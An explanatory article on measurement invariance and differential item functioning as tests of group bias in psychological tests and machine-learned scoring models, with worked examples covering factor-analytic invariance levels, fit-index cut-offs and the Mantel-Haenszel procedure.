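# Measurement invariance and differential item functioning as tests for group bias in predictive models

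## What does it mean for a measurement to be biased against a group?

Institutions use psychological test scores to help decide who gets a university place, a job or a diagnosis. In psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, a test is biased against a group if its members get systematically lower scores than other people with the same level of the attribute being measured. Psychometricians look for this bias with two kinds of statistical methods. Measurement invariance testing compares a whole measurement model between groups. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis takes one test question, or item, at a time and compares the responses of people from different groups who have the same level of the attribute. Both methods originated in work on school examinations, aptitude tests and questionnaires, and researchers have begun to apply them to machine-learned models that score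 personality, mood or writing skill from text, speech or video.

### Constructs, scores and reliability

Extraversion, depression and writing skill are constructs, which are psychological attributes that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists can observe behaviour, such as how strongly someone agrees with ten statements like "I start conversations with strangers". A statistical model of the questionnaire includes a variable called the latent trait, written θ (theta), for the person's true level of the construct, which underlies their answers. The observed score, written X, is the person's score on the questionnaire.

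X is never a clean reading of θ. People misread a statement, tick the wrong box or happen to be in a sociable mood that afternoon. In the simplest model X = θ + E, where E is random error unrelated to θ. Reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from the latent trait:

reliability = Var(θ) / [Var(θ) + Var(E)]

If true levels have a variance of 80 and errors a variance of 20, reliability is 0.8. Researchers can't observe true levels directly, so they estimate reliability from the consistency of scores. They give the same people the test twice, give them two parallel versions, or check how closely the items within one version agree.

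A reliable test can still be badly biased. If a questionnaire scores every member of one group four points too low, it does so each time they take it, and their ranking within the group doesn't change. Averaging over a large group tends to cancel out random error, but it leaves the four-point bias unchanged.

### A model that scores extraversion from interviews

Suppose that a company wants to score the extraversion of job applicants from transcripts of their interviews. It recruits 3,000 volunteers. Each sits a recorded interview and fills in an extraversion questionnaire with a score from 0 to 100. Software turns every transcript into features, meaning numbers such as the length of the answers, the frequency of "we" and the count of words about friends and parties. A learning algorithm then looks for a rule that gets from the features to the questionnaire scores. In the simplest case the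 rule is a weighted sum,

predicted score = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ,

where each x is a feature and the algorithm picks the weights β that bring the predictions close to the questionnaire scores. More elaborate algorithms also find curves and interactions, and can cope with more features than there are people. The company checks the finished model on volunteers whose data the algorithm never had, usually by correlating predicted scores with questionnaire scores. After that it needs only the transcripts.

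This is supervised learning, and the observed questionnaire score is the label the model learns to predict. Real systems are trained the same way. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias (MLMB)*, by Tay, Woo and colleagues, describes a model trained on the Facebook posts of more than 60,000 users to predict their self-reported personality scores.

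The label is itself an X, with a reliability below 1 and possibly a bias of its own, so "ground truth", as engineers often call it, is too strong a name. The label also depends on whom the company chose to ask. If friends had rated each volunteer, the model would have learned something a little different. The label and the model's input can also come from different settings. A questionnaire asks how someone generally behaves, while a job interview invites people to present themselves at their best. The label can therefore differ from the construct, and the predicted score can differ from the label. A high correlation between predicted scores and labels on new volunteers is evidence only about the second difference. Tay and colleagues make the same point in psychometric terms. A conventional measurement model relates scores to a latent trait, whereas a trained model has only the label as a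 proxy for that trait, so their definition of machine-learning measurement bias compares predicted scores with labels.

The applicants fall into two groups. The reference group is interviewed in their first language, and the focal group, which the model may disadvantage, is interviewed in a second language. If most volunteers spoke their first language, and the talkative ones had high questionnaire scores, the algorithm will have put a large weight on long answers. A very outgoing person who is searching for words in a second language may give short answers, so the model could underestimate how outgoing they are.

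### The definition of unbiased measurement

Write G for the group that a person belongs to. A measurement is unbiased with respect to G if

P(X | θ, G) = P(X | θ)

for every group and every level of θ. P stands for a probability distribution, and the vertical bar means "among people who share". On the left is the distribution of scores among people with a given trait level in a given group. On the right is the distribution among everyone with that trait level, whatever their group. When the two are equal, somebody who already knows a person's θ learns nothing more about the likely score from hearing which group the person belongs to. Statisticians call this conditional independence; psychometricians call it measurement invariance. X can be the answer to a single item, the total on a questionnaire or the predicted score of the interview model.

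The equation requires the whole distribution of scores, not just the average, to be the same across groups at each trait level. If the interview model's scores varied more for second-language speakers than for others at the same trait level, but had the same average, they would not be systematically too low for either group, but invariance would still fail.

It puts no condition at all on how θ itself is distributed in each group. The average score of a group g depends on two things:

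A measurement is biased against a group if its members score lower, on average, than members of other groups who have the same level of the trait being measured. If X is the score, θ is the trait level, and G is the group, then a group's average score is E(X | G = g) = Σ E(X | θ, G = g) · P(θ | G = g), summed over the levels of θ. Two groups' averages can therefore differ because the groups have different distributions of the trait, because people with the same trait level score differently depending on their group, or both. Only the second is measurement bias, so a difference in average scores is not enough to show that a measurement is biased.

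The first factor is the average score that people at a given trait level receive, and invariance makes it the same in every group. The second is the share of the group at that level. A difference in the second factor is a true group difference, which the DIF literature calls impact. ("True" here carries no claim about causes. Unequal schooling can produce a true difference in reading skill.)

A numerical example shows how the two factors combine. It assumes that extraversion has only two levels, low and high, and that scores contain no random error. In the reference group, people low in extraversion score 40, people high in extraversion score 60, and half the people are at each level. The table compares this group with three possible focal groups.

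| Group | Score at low θ | Score at high θ | Share with high θ | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40 | 60 | 50% | 50 |
| Focal, case A | 40 | 60 | 30% | 46 |
| Focal, case B | 36 | 56 | 70% | 50 |
| Focal, case C | 44 | 56 | 50% | 50 |

In case A the groups' average scores differ by four points because the focal group has fewer extraverts. There is no bias, since equally extraverted people get equal scores. In case B the average scores match, but every member of the focal group scores four points too low. The averages don't show this error because the focal group has a larger share of extraverts. In case C the groups don't differ in true extraversion or in average score, but the model overrates the focal group's introverts and underrates its extraverts. Tay and colleagues call this compensatory bias because the errors cancel in the mean.

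The cancelling does not help the applicants. If the company interviews everyone who scores 58 or more, it interviews half of the reference group but, in case B, nobody from the focal group, even though the focal group has more extraverts.

A gap in averages is just as ambiguous. The focal group's average of 46 in case A would also appear if half the group were extraverts and the model scored every member four points too low. Averages alone cannot distinguish these two explanations, even with a larger sample. An investigator needs a way to find people from both groups who have the same θ, but θ is unobserved. Most of the technical work on invariance and DIF addresses this problem.

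### Predictive bias and unequal outcomes

People also use "bias" to mean predictive bias or unequal outcomes. Predictive bias is present when the same score forecasts different outcomes for members of different groups. The outcome is something later and outside the construct, such as first-year sales or college graduation. Unequal outcomes are differences in who gets selected. American employment specialists use the term "adverse impact" when one group is selected much less often, which is not what "impact" means in DIF research.

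Biased predictions and unequal selection rates can each occur without measurement bias. Suppose the interview model is invariant and the company uses one regression line to predict everyone's sales from extraversion. If managers give the smaller accounts to second-language staff, those staff will sell less than their scores predict. The forecast is then biased even though the measurement of extraversion is not. Similarly, in case A with the cut-off at 58, the company calls back 50% of one group and 30% of the other, even though the scores are accurate.

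Whether to select on extraversion at all is a separate question, and Tay and colleagues think a gap of this sort should prompt it. They note that women on average report more extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism than men, so a model that reproduced those differences might be capturing real ones. But the evidence is self-reported, and a difference in self-reports reflects a true difference in the traits only if the questionnaire is invariant between women and men.

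### From regression lines to single items

The first formal definitions of test bias were about prediction. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace them to the scrutiny of tests that followed the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1968, T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed fitting a single regression line from test scores to a criterion such as college grades. The test is biased for a subgroup if that line consistently predicts too high or too low for its members. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little sign of bias against Black students. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

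That result is hard to interpret because Cleary's test assumes that the criterion, in this case grades, is unbiased. If the grades were biased against Black students, a fair test would appear to overpredict their performance. The same problem can arise with any predictor trained on labels. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that the discussion had assumed a criterion that was perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased. Other researchers proposed rival fairness criteria, several of which conflict with one another, and by the late 1970s this line of work had largely stalled.

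Meanwhile, researchers were starting to look for bias in individual test items. In 1979 Janice Scheuneman called an item unbiased if people with the same ability in the area being tested have the same probability of answering correctly, whichever group they belong to. Cleary had compared the outcomes of people with the same score, whereas Scheuneman compared the answers of people with the same ability. Machine-learning researchers have a similar pair of criteria, sufficiency and separation, defined on decisions and true outcomes. Item-level analysis was also practical, because a test maker who uses the total test score as the measure of ability can do the analysis on the day of the test, without having to wait for college grades or trust them.

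But a total score is only an estimate of ability. In *Contingency Table Models for Assessing Item Bias* (1982), Gideon Mellenbergh distinguished Scheuneman's method, which compares people with the same observed score, from latent trait models, which compare people with the same latent ability. In 1980, Frederic Lord had already stated the latent version for items with right and wrong answers, requiring that the curve relating ability to probability of success be the same in every group. Mellenbergh generalized this requirement in 1989: score and group must be conditionally independent given θ.

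Machine learning researchers first took up the older half of this history, which concerns prediction. In a 2019 survey, Hutchinson and Mitchell found many modern fairness criteria that matched proposals from the 1970s, but they knew of no machine learning counterpart to differential item functioning.

### What the 2014 Standards require

The *2014 Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* set out the American testing profession's obligations. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) produced them jointly with the American Psychological Association and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). This edition merged three earlier chapters into one on fairness and made fairness part of validity, which is whether the evidence supports how people interpret and use a score.

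*Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups* (Rodriguez and Thurlow, 2025) lists the chapter's four views of fairness as equitable treatment during testing, lack of measurement bias, access to the construct, and valid interpretation and use of individual scores. The chapter's overarching standard is that test makers should minimise construct-irrelevant variance, meaning score differences that come from something other than the construct. Fluency in a second language would be an example in the interview model. More specific standards cover the design, administration and scoring of tests, the validity of interpretations for the intended population, accommodations that remove irrelevant barriers, and safeguards against inappropriate interpretation. An invariance or DIF analysis bears most directly on lack of measurement bias, and it cannot show, for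 instance, that every applicant had a quiet room.

A measurement can be unbiased even if groups have different average scores, as in case A. NCME's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019), a reply to critics of college admissions tests, quotes the Standards as saying that group differences should trigger "heightened scrutiny" for sources of bias but do not in themselves show that a test is biased. NCME also attributes the score gaps to unequal educational opportunity. That may well be correct, but it needs separate evidence, because a lack of proof that the test is biased doesn't show what caused the gaps.

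Some people in the profession think a test can be technically sound and still be unfit for use. Rodriguez and Thurlow imagine a diagnostic reading test that selects 80% to 90% of the students of color in a large population for remedial teaching, but only 10% of the White students. They would drop the test regardless of its psychometric quality.

A joint committee is now revising the Standards. AERA announced its members in June 2024, in *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that respondents wanted the new edition to address artificial intelligence and machine learning.

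## How is measurement invariance tested with factor analysis?

Researchers can't observe a person's θ directly, but most questionnaires contain several items about the same trait, and people's answers to those items tend to be correlated. Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that use these correlations to estimate how strongly each item depends on the trait. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies beforehand which items reflect which trait. Karl Jöreskog extended this method to several groups at once in 1971. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig et al., 2022) describes the extended method, multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, as the predominant tool for testing invariance.

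### The multi-group factor model

For a person in group g, the model is

x = τ_g + Λ_g ξ + δ

Here x is the list of the person's answers, and ξ (xi) is the latent trait. Factor analysts usually write ξ instead of θ, and they also call the trait the common factor. The intercepts are τ (tau), the loadings are Λ (lambda) and the residuals are δ (delta). Each item has its own intercept, loading and residual, so the equation for a single item describes a straight line with scatter around it. The subscript g marks quantities that may differ between groups, and the variance of the residuals may differ too.

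Suppose the volunteers from the interview example rate four statements about extraversion from 1 to 7. The researcher scales the trait to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the reference group, so someone with ξ = 2 is very outgoing.

An item's intercept is the expected answer of a person with ξ = 0. If it is higher in one group, its members give higher answers than equally extraverted people in other groups, by the same amount at every trait level. Cole and Lacey, in *Algorithms for Measurement Invariance Testing* (2023), describe a real shift in the level of an item, from a questionnaire on which parents of 198 children on the autism spectrum reported their child's anxiety. At the same level of social anxiety, parents were less likely to agree that their child "is shy" if the child had a high score on a separate social communication questionnaire.

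The loading is the slope of the line, or how much the expected answer changes for each one-unit rise in the trait. Cole and Lacey illustrate unequal loadings with a measure of responsive parenting that counts how often a parent drives a child to school. More responsive parents may well drive more often in the suburbs, but in a city they may walk or take the bus with the child instead, so the count rises less with responsiveness.

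The residual covers everything else that affects an answer, such as a misread word or a dislike of one kind of party. Its variance describes how widely the answers of people with the same trait level scatter around the line. Volunteers who read the statements in a second language might misread more of them, which could increase the scatter without changing their average answers.

Although ξ is unobserved, the model has consequences that a researcher can check. Let κ_g (kappa) be the mean of the trait in group g and φ_g (phi) its variance. If the residuals of different items are uncorrelated, then

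mean answer to item j = τ_jg + λ_jg κ_g

covariance of items j and k = λ_jg λ_kg φ_g

Software estimates the parameters by bringing the item means, variances and covariances implied by the model as close as possible to those in the data. A true group difference appears in the trait's mean κ or variance φ, and measurement bias appears in the intercepts, loadings or residual variances. The trait has no natural scale, so the researcher has to set one, either by fixing the trait's mean and variance in the reference group or by fixing one item's intercept at 0 and its loading at 1.

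### What unequal intercepts and loadings do to scores

Each volunteer's extraversion score is the average of the four ratings. Its expected value is the average intercept plus the average loading times ξ. Suppose every loading is 0.8 and every intercept is 4, except that "I start conversations with strangers" has an intercept of 4.5 in the focal group, perhaps because many of its members are new to the country and have few acquaintances to talk to, whatever their personality.

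Both groups have a latent mean of 0, so they are equally extraverted. The reference group averages 4, and the focal group averages (4.5 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 4.125, so one item raises the focal group's mean by 0.125. A researcher who attributed this gap to the trait would conclude that the focal group is 0.125/0.8, or about 0.16 standard deviations, more extraverted. On a twenty-item scale, the same item would raise the mean by only 0.025. If the company trains its interview model on such averages, or on factor scores (a factor model's estimates of each person's ξ), the labels can contain this kind of error.

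Unequal loadings have a less consistent effect. Suppose an item has an intercept of 4 in both groups but a loading of 0.8 in the reference group and 0.5 in the focal group.

| Trait level ξ | Expected answer, reference group | Expected answer, focal group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.4 | 3.0 | −0.6 |
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 0.6 |

The gap is 0.3ξ, so it grows with the trait and reaches 0.6 at ξ = 2. Below ξ = 0 it changes sign, and the focal group's introverts score too high on the item, as in case C of the earlier example. The item looks harmless if both groups have a latent mean of 0, because their average answers match, but if both have a latent mean of 1, the focal group averages 0.3 lower despite no true difference.

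Unequal loadings also distort relationships between variables. Suppose extraversion has a covariance of 0.5 with the number of friends in both groups. The item's covariance with the number of friends is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 in the reference group and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the focal group. Someone who looked only at the item could wrongly conclude that extraversion is less related to the number of friends among second-language speakers.

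### The four levels of invariance

Researchers usually test the equalities in a fixed order, which Leitgöb and colleagues trace to William Meredith's 1993 work. Each level keeps the constraints of the previous one and adds another set, so the models are nested.

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What a researcher may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of factors and which items load on each | Nothing yet |
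| Metric, or weak | Also the loadings | Covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients |
| Scalar, or strong | Also the intercepts | Latent means as well |
| Strict | Also the residual variances | Nothing further at the group level |

Configural invariance would fail if the extraversion statements formed one factor among first-language speakers but split into two among second-language speakers, one for liking company and one for confidence in speaking. A single "extraversion" score would then measure different things in the two groups.

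With metric invariance, a one-unit difference in the trait has the same effect on the answers in every group. This removes the distortion in the friendship example, so researchers can compare how extraversion covaries with other variables. They still can't compare means, because an unequal intercept could produce a gap like the 0.125 above.

Under scalar invariance, people with the same trait level have the same expected answers whichever group they belong to:

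E(x | ξ, G) = E(x | ξ)

Under scalar invariance, which Cole and Lacey call first-order invariance, any difference between groups in average answers must come from the trait. Researchers therefore treat it as the requirement for comparing latent means.

The linear model treats answers as continuous, but ratings on a short scale fall into ordered categories. For such items, researchers often add thresholds, which govern how likely people at a given trait level are to choose each category. A common belief is that scalar invariance justifies comparing both latent means and average observed scores on these items, but Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) conclude in *Does strict invariance matter?* that this is only partly true.

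Strict invariance comes closest to the full definition of unbiased measurement, and it meets that definition when items are continuous and their residuals are normally distributed. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies don't test for strict invariance because it doesn't affect comparisons of latent means.

Meredith argued, however, that comparing individuals requires strict invariance, because unequal residual variances change people's chances of admission. Suppose the cut-off is 58 on a 100-point scale and an applicant's expected score is 50. The applicant has a 2% chance of passing if scores vary around their expected value with a standard deviation of 4, and a 16% chance if the standard deviation is 8. For an applicant with an expected score of 66, the larger standard deviation lowers the chance from 98% to 84%.

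Even strict invariance doesn't guarantee that the same score is evidence of the same trait level. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, starts from the practitioner's position of knowing two people's scores but not their traits. Because scores contain error, the best estimate of a person's trait lies somewhere between what the score suggests and the mean of the person's group, and it lies closer to the group mean when the score is less reliable. Under scalar invariance, with a latent mean of 0 in the reference group and κ in the focal group, the estimates for two people with the same total score differ by

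κ(1 − ω_F) + (ω_F − ω_R)C

where ω (omega) is the reliability of the total score in each group, F and R stand for focal and reference, and C is the score converted to the scale of the trait. If reliability is 0.8 in both groups and the latent means are half a standard deviation apart, the difference is 0.1 standard deviations.

Sočan re-analysed Slovenian data from a ten-item resilience questionnaire that fitted the scalar model well across two levels of education. The more educated group had a latent mean 0.342 standard deviations higher and a reliability of 0.788, against 0.840 in the other group. For people with equal scores, estimated resilience differed between the groups by more than 0.2 standard deviations only at scores of 12 or lower out of 40. Sočan tentatively treats differences up to that limit as negligible. For a reasonably reliable scale, such differences may be small over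 most of the score range.

### Constraining, refitting and comparing

To test a level of invariance, researchers fit the model once with the relevant parameters free to differ between groups and once with them constrained to be equal, and check how much worse the constrained model fits the data. The configural model has no less constrained model to compare it with, so researchers judge it by its overall fit and by whether the items have sizeable loadings in every group.

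The misfit comes from the item about strangers. The focal group's average answer is 0.5 higher on that item and no higher on the other three. In a model with equal intercepts, only a difference in the latent mean can produce gaps in the averages, and because every loading is 0.8, it produces the same gap on all four items. The best compromise is a gap of 0.125 on each, which is 0.375 too small for the biased item and 0.125 too large for the others. These errors are the evidence against scalar invariance.

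The traditional measure of misfit is the chi-square statistic (χ²), which is roughly the sample size times the discrepancy between the observed means and covariances and those the model implies. If the constrained parameters are equal, the rise in χ² follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of new constraints. For four items and two groups, equal loadings add three constraints, because one is already used to set the factor's unit. Equal intercepts add another three, and equal residual variances add four. The researcher rejects the equality when χ² rises by more than chance would plausibly produce.

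The result of the χ² difference test depends heavily on sample size. If constraining the intercepts to be equal across groups increases the discrepancy between model and data by 0.005, χ² rises by about 2.5 with 500 people and about 25 with 5,000. The 5% threshold for three degrees of freedom is 7.8, so the same small difference in intercepts is significant only in the larger sample.

Many researchers therefore look at the change in a fit index, most often the comparative fit index (CFI):

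CFI = 1 − d_M / d_B

Each d is a model's χ² minus its degrees of freedom, or zero if that is negative. The subscript M stands for the researcher's model and B for a baseline model in which the items are uncorrelated. A CFI of 1 means no misfit beyond what chance would produce, and researchers commonly consider a value above 0.95 a good fit.

Researchers usually treat a fall in CFI of more than 0.01 as evidence against invariance. This cut-off comes from Cheung and Rensvold (2002), who examined 20 fit indices in a two-group simulation. They recommended CFI and two others because changes in these three did not depend on sample size or model complexity in the simulation. Many researchers apply a similar limit of 0.01 to a rise in RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, which measures misfit per degree of freedom.

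The two approaches can disagree about the same data. *A Self-Determination Perspective in Healthcare* (2026) gives these results for two professional groups in an Italian sample:

| Model | χ² | Degrees of freedom | χ² minus degrees of freedom | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 1191.47 | 440 | 751.47 | 0.921 |
| Metric | 1237.05 | 458 | 779.05 | 0.918 |
| Scalar | 1343.57 | 476 | 867.57 | 0.909 |

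Constraining the loadings to be equal across groups raises χ² by 45.58, and constraining the intercepts as well raises it by a further 106.52. Each step adds 18 degrees of freedom, for which the 5% threshold is 28.9, so both constraints fail if the χ² values are simply subtracted. But CFI falls by only 0.003 and then 0.009, and the researchers accepted both constraints because they used a drop of 0.01 as the cutoff.

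The two results disagree because CFI measures a model's misfit relative to that of a baseline model. The configural model's figures imply a misfit of about 9,500 for the baseline model. Equal intercepts add about 89, which is far more than expected by chance but less than 1% of 9,500. The
 result is clearer in *Psychometric properties and population norms of the Brief Symptom Inventory-18* (2026), which compared women and men on an 18-item symptom scale in a representative German sample and found that CFI changed by at most 0.001 at any step.

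### How far can a fixed cut-off be trusted?

The 0.01 limit is not derived mathematically. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance* (2008), Meade, Johnson and Braddy simulated data that lacked invariance and suggested a stricter limit of 0.002 for the change in CFI. The Italian study would fail at both steps under that limit.

Khademi, Wells and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Appropriacy of CFI and TLI Cutoff Value in Multiple-Group CFA Test*, tried the 0.01 rule on simulated tests of 40 right-or-wrong questions, in 108 conditions that varied the sample size and the properties of the questions. They changed the difficulty of 10% or 20% of the questions for one group, which created a half-point difference in expected total score between equally proficient people. In the conditions with 500 people per group and a model that allowed for guessing,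 CFI fell by 0.003 at most, so the rule missed the bias every time. An item-by-item check on a few of the other conditions detected the altered questions.

Khademi and colleagues chose a cut-off of half a point out of 40 because rounding can turn that into a whole point, which could matter to someone near a pass mark. A researcher who only wants to compare group averages might reasonably ignore a difference that small, so the two purposes need different cut-offs.

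The CFI cut-off doesn't carry over well from one test to another, and the baseline in the formula is one likely reason. A long scale with strongly correlated items has a large baseline misfit, so bias in a few items changes the ratio very little. D'Urso, Roover and colleagues (2022) found that how well CFI and RMSEA performed with categorical items depended largely on the length of the scale. *Fit Index Criteria for Multisample SEM with Ordinal Data*, a conference paper from April 2026, reports that cut-offs derived from continuous data often work poorly with ordinal answers.

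*Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* proposes replacing the fixed cut-off with one that software derives by simulation from the researcher's own model and data. This cut-off accounts for the sample and model, but how much bias is tolerable still depends on what the scores are for. To help judge that, a researcher can calculate how far the unequal parameters would shift people's scores, as in the 0.125-point example.

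Pokropek and Pokropek (2021), in *Deep Neural Networks for Detecting Statistical Model Misspecifications*, note that the classical tests can show whether invariance holds for a set of items but usually not which items violate it. To find those items, researchers often use the modification index, which estimates how much χ² would fall if they removed one equality constraint. The index has no agreed threshold, and it works well only if the other constraints are roughly correct. Once researchers have identified the likely items, they may accept partial invariance, in which some parameters differ between groups, or use alignment, which looks for latent means that keep those differences small.

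### How often do psychologists test invariance?

Most published comparisons of group means come with no test of measurement invariance. In *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues (2023) reviewed 426 articles with open data. The review was preregistered and the articles came from two psychology journals (replication data: D'Urso, Maassen and colleagues, 2022). In 96 of the articles, the reviewers found 929 comparisons of average scale scores between groups, experimental conditions or points in time. Only 4% of these comparisons came with an invariance test. The tests were generally poorly reported, and the reviewers could not reproduce any of the results.

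Maassen and colleagues then ran their own tests on the 174 comparisons with enough data for a sufficiently powerful test. Scalar invariance held in 26% of them, and another 16% reached only an intermediate level of invariance. In the remaining 58%, not even the configural model was acceptable. An exploratory analysis suggested that the number of factors differed between the groups in nearly half of these failures.

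These rates come from articles with open data and adequate samples, so they may not hold for psychology in general. They also depend on the criteria for acceptable fit, which have the difficulties just described. A failed test also doesn't prove that a published difference is wrong, since the bias might be tiny or might have hidden part of a larger true difference. Still, in about three-quarters of the comparisons the team could test, readers had no good basis for attributing the whole difference in means to the trait.

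Researchers who run these tests sometimes make mistakes. *Degrees of Freedom in Multigroup Confirmatory Factor Analyses* reports discrepancies in the degrees of freedom in about a quarter of the articles examined, more often for the metric and scalar models. A wrong number of degrees of freedom can mean the researchers fitted a different model from the one they described.

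## How is differential item functioning detected in a single item?

A failed invariance test usually doesn't show which item is responsible, so analysts use DIF analysis to examine the items one at a time. Psychometricians developed most DIF methods for questions with right and wrong answers, but the methods work for any response with two values, including agreement or disagreement with a statement and a model's decision to accept or reject an applicant.

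### Matching people on the construct

Suppose that 60% of the reference group and 52% of the focal group solve a word problem in a mathematics test, which the focal group takes in a second language. To find out whether the wording puts the focal group at a disadvantage, the analyst splits everyone into low and high scorers on the whole test. If 40% of the low scorers and 80% of the high scorers solve the problem in both groups, the item shows no DIF. The eight-point gap then comes entirely from impact, because half of the reference group but only 30% of the focal group are high scorers. The item would show DIF if members of the focal group did worse on it than members of the reference group with the same test score.

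The matching variable is the score that the analyst uses to sort people. It is usually the total test score, but some analysts use the rest score, which leaves out the item under study, or an estimate of ability. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) describes a procedure with ten ability bands, each holding a tenth of the reference group.

A total score is only a stand-in for θ, and a fair item can show DIF if the stand-in is poor. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) gives an example in its DIF primer. If a mathematics test has many algebra questions and few geometry questions, people with the same total are well matched on algebra but perhaps not on geometry. The geometry questions may then show DIF although nothing is wrong with them. ETS therefore warns that DIF is not the same as bias.

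Random error also affects the matching. As Sočan's formula showed, people with equal scores have slightly different expected trait levels if their groups have different means, so a true group difference can partly show up as a difference in how matched people answer the item. If other items in the test are biased, their bias also affects the total score used for matching.

### The Mantel-Haenszel test

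Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published their test in 1959 for use in biostatistics. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) discussed it as a way to study item bias, and *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) described it as the procedure ETS used to detect DIF.

At each score level k, the analyst counts four numbers: A and B are the right and wrong answers in the reference group, and C and D are the right and wrong answers in the focal group. N is their sum. The odds of a right answer are the number right divided by the number wrong, so the odds ratio at one level is (A/B)/(C/D), or AD/BC. The Mantel-Haenszel estimate pools the levels into a common odds ratio:

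α = Σ(A_k D_k / N_k) / Σ(B_k C_k / N_k)

A value of 1 means that matched people have the same odds in both groups. A value above 1 means that the item favours the reference group.

Suppose the word problem has the following results at three score levels, with 100 people from each group at every level.

| Score level | Reference right / wrong | Focal right / wrong | AD/N | BC/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
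| Low | 40 / 60 | 30 / 70 | 14.0 | 9.0 |
| Middle | 60 / 40 | 50 / 50 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| High | 80 / 20 | 72 / 28 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| Sum | 180 / 120 | 152 / 148 | 40.2 | 26.2 |

The common odds ratio is 40.2/26.2, or about 1.53. The separate odds ratios at the three levels are 1.56, 1.50 and 1.56, so the common ratio describes all three well.

The significance test compares the reference group's number of right answers with the number expected if group membership made no difference at a given score. At the low level, 70 of the 200 people answered correctly. The reference group makes up half of the 200, so its expected number is 35. The expected numbers at the other levels are 55 and 76, which brings the total to 166. The reference group actually gave 180 right answers, 14 more than expected.

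The variance of the count at each level, if chance alone divides the right answers between the groups, is

V_k = (A_k + B_k)(C_k + D_k)(A_k + C_k)(B_k + D_k) / [N_k²(N_k − 1)]

This gives 11.43, 12.44 and 9.17, which add up to 33.04. The test statistic is

χ² = (|14| − 0.5)² / 33.04 ≈ 5.5

The 0.5 is a continuity correction, used because counts are whole numbers while the chi-square distribution is continuous. The result is significant because it exceeds 3.84, the 5% threshold with one degree of freedom. Chance would produce a value this large about 2% of the time.

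ETS converts the odds ratio to its own scale of item difficulty, called delta:

Δ = −2.35 ln(α) = −2.35 × 0.428 ≈ −1.01

A delta of zero means no DIF, and a negative delta means that the item is harder for the focal group than for matched members of the reference group. At an odds ratio of 1.53, about 40% of the focal group answers correctly when 50% of the reference group does, and about 85% when 90% of the reference group does. The same delta therefore corresponds to a smaller gap in percentage points on very easy or very hard items.

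### The ETS classes

Test makers commonly sort items into three classes by the size and significance of delta. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) uses these classes for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US government's survey of school achievement. NCES's *Categorization of Items According to DIF Criteria* (2008) gives the following rules.

| Class | Rule | Meaning |
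|---|---|---|
| A | Δ is not significantly different from 0, or is smaller than 1 in absolute value | No DIF |
| B | Everything that is neither A nor C | Weak indication of DIF |
| C | Δ is larger than 1.5 in absolute value and significantly larger than 1 | Strong indication of DIF |

The word problem falls in class B because its delta differs significantly from zero and is just over 1 in absolute value, but well short of 1.5. A committee of test developers and subject specialists reviews every class C item and judges whether the difference is unfairly related to group membership.

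The categories have sharp boundaries, but the estimates used to assign items to them are imprecise. If one more high-scoring member of the focal group had solved the problem, delta would have been −0.97 and the item would have been in A. It would also have been in A with half as many people at every level and the same percentages, because χ² would have been 2.5.

The rule for C is hard to meet. Delta has a standard error of about 0.41 in the example, so in a sample of this size the estimate must be roughly 1.7 or more to be significantly larger than 1. A bigger sample shrinks the standard error, but the estimate must still be at least 1.5. If the true delta is exactly 1.5, about half of all estimates fall below 1.5 however many people take the test. Zwick (2012) found in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* that the C rule often had low detection rates even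 in large samples.

### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

In the word problem, the focal group's disadvantage is about the same at every score level. Other items favour one group at low levels and the other at high levels. Item response theory (IRT), a family of models for how the probability of an answer depends on the latent trait, makes the distinction exact. The two-parameter logistic model uses the curve

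P(right answer | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

The difficulty b is the trait level at which the probability is 50%. The discrimination a determines how steeply the curve rises there. On the log-odds scale, the curve is a straight line, a(θ − b), so a is its slope, as a loading is in factor analysis.

If the two groups have the same a but different b, their lines are parallel and the gap in log odds is constant, which is called uniform DIF. If a differs, the gap changes with θ and the DIF is non-uniform. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two invented items. On the first, a is 1 in both groups, and b is 0 in the reference group and 0.5 in the focal group. On the second, b is 0 in both groups, and a is 1.5 in the reference group and 0.5 in the focal group.

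| θ | Uniform: reference | Uniform: focal | Non-uniform: reference | Non-uniform: focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 8% | 5% | 27% |
| −1 | 27% | 18% | 18% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 82% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 82% | 95% | 73% |

On the first item, the focal group's curve is the reference group's curve shifted half a unit to the right. The gap in percentage points varies with ability, but the gap in log odds is 0.5 at every ability level. On the second item, the curves cross at θ = 0. Below that point, members of the focal group do better than members of the reference group of the same ability, and above it they do worse.

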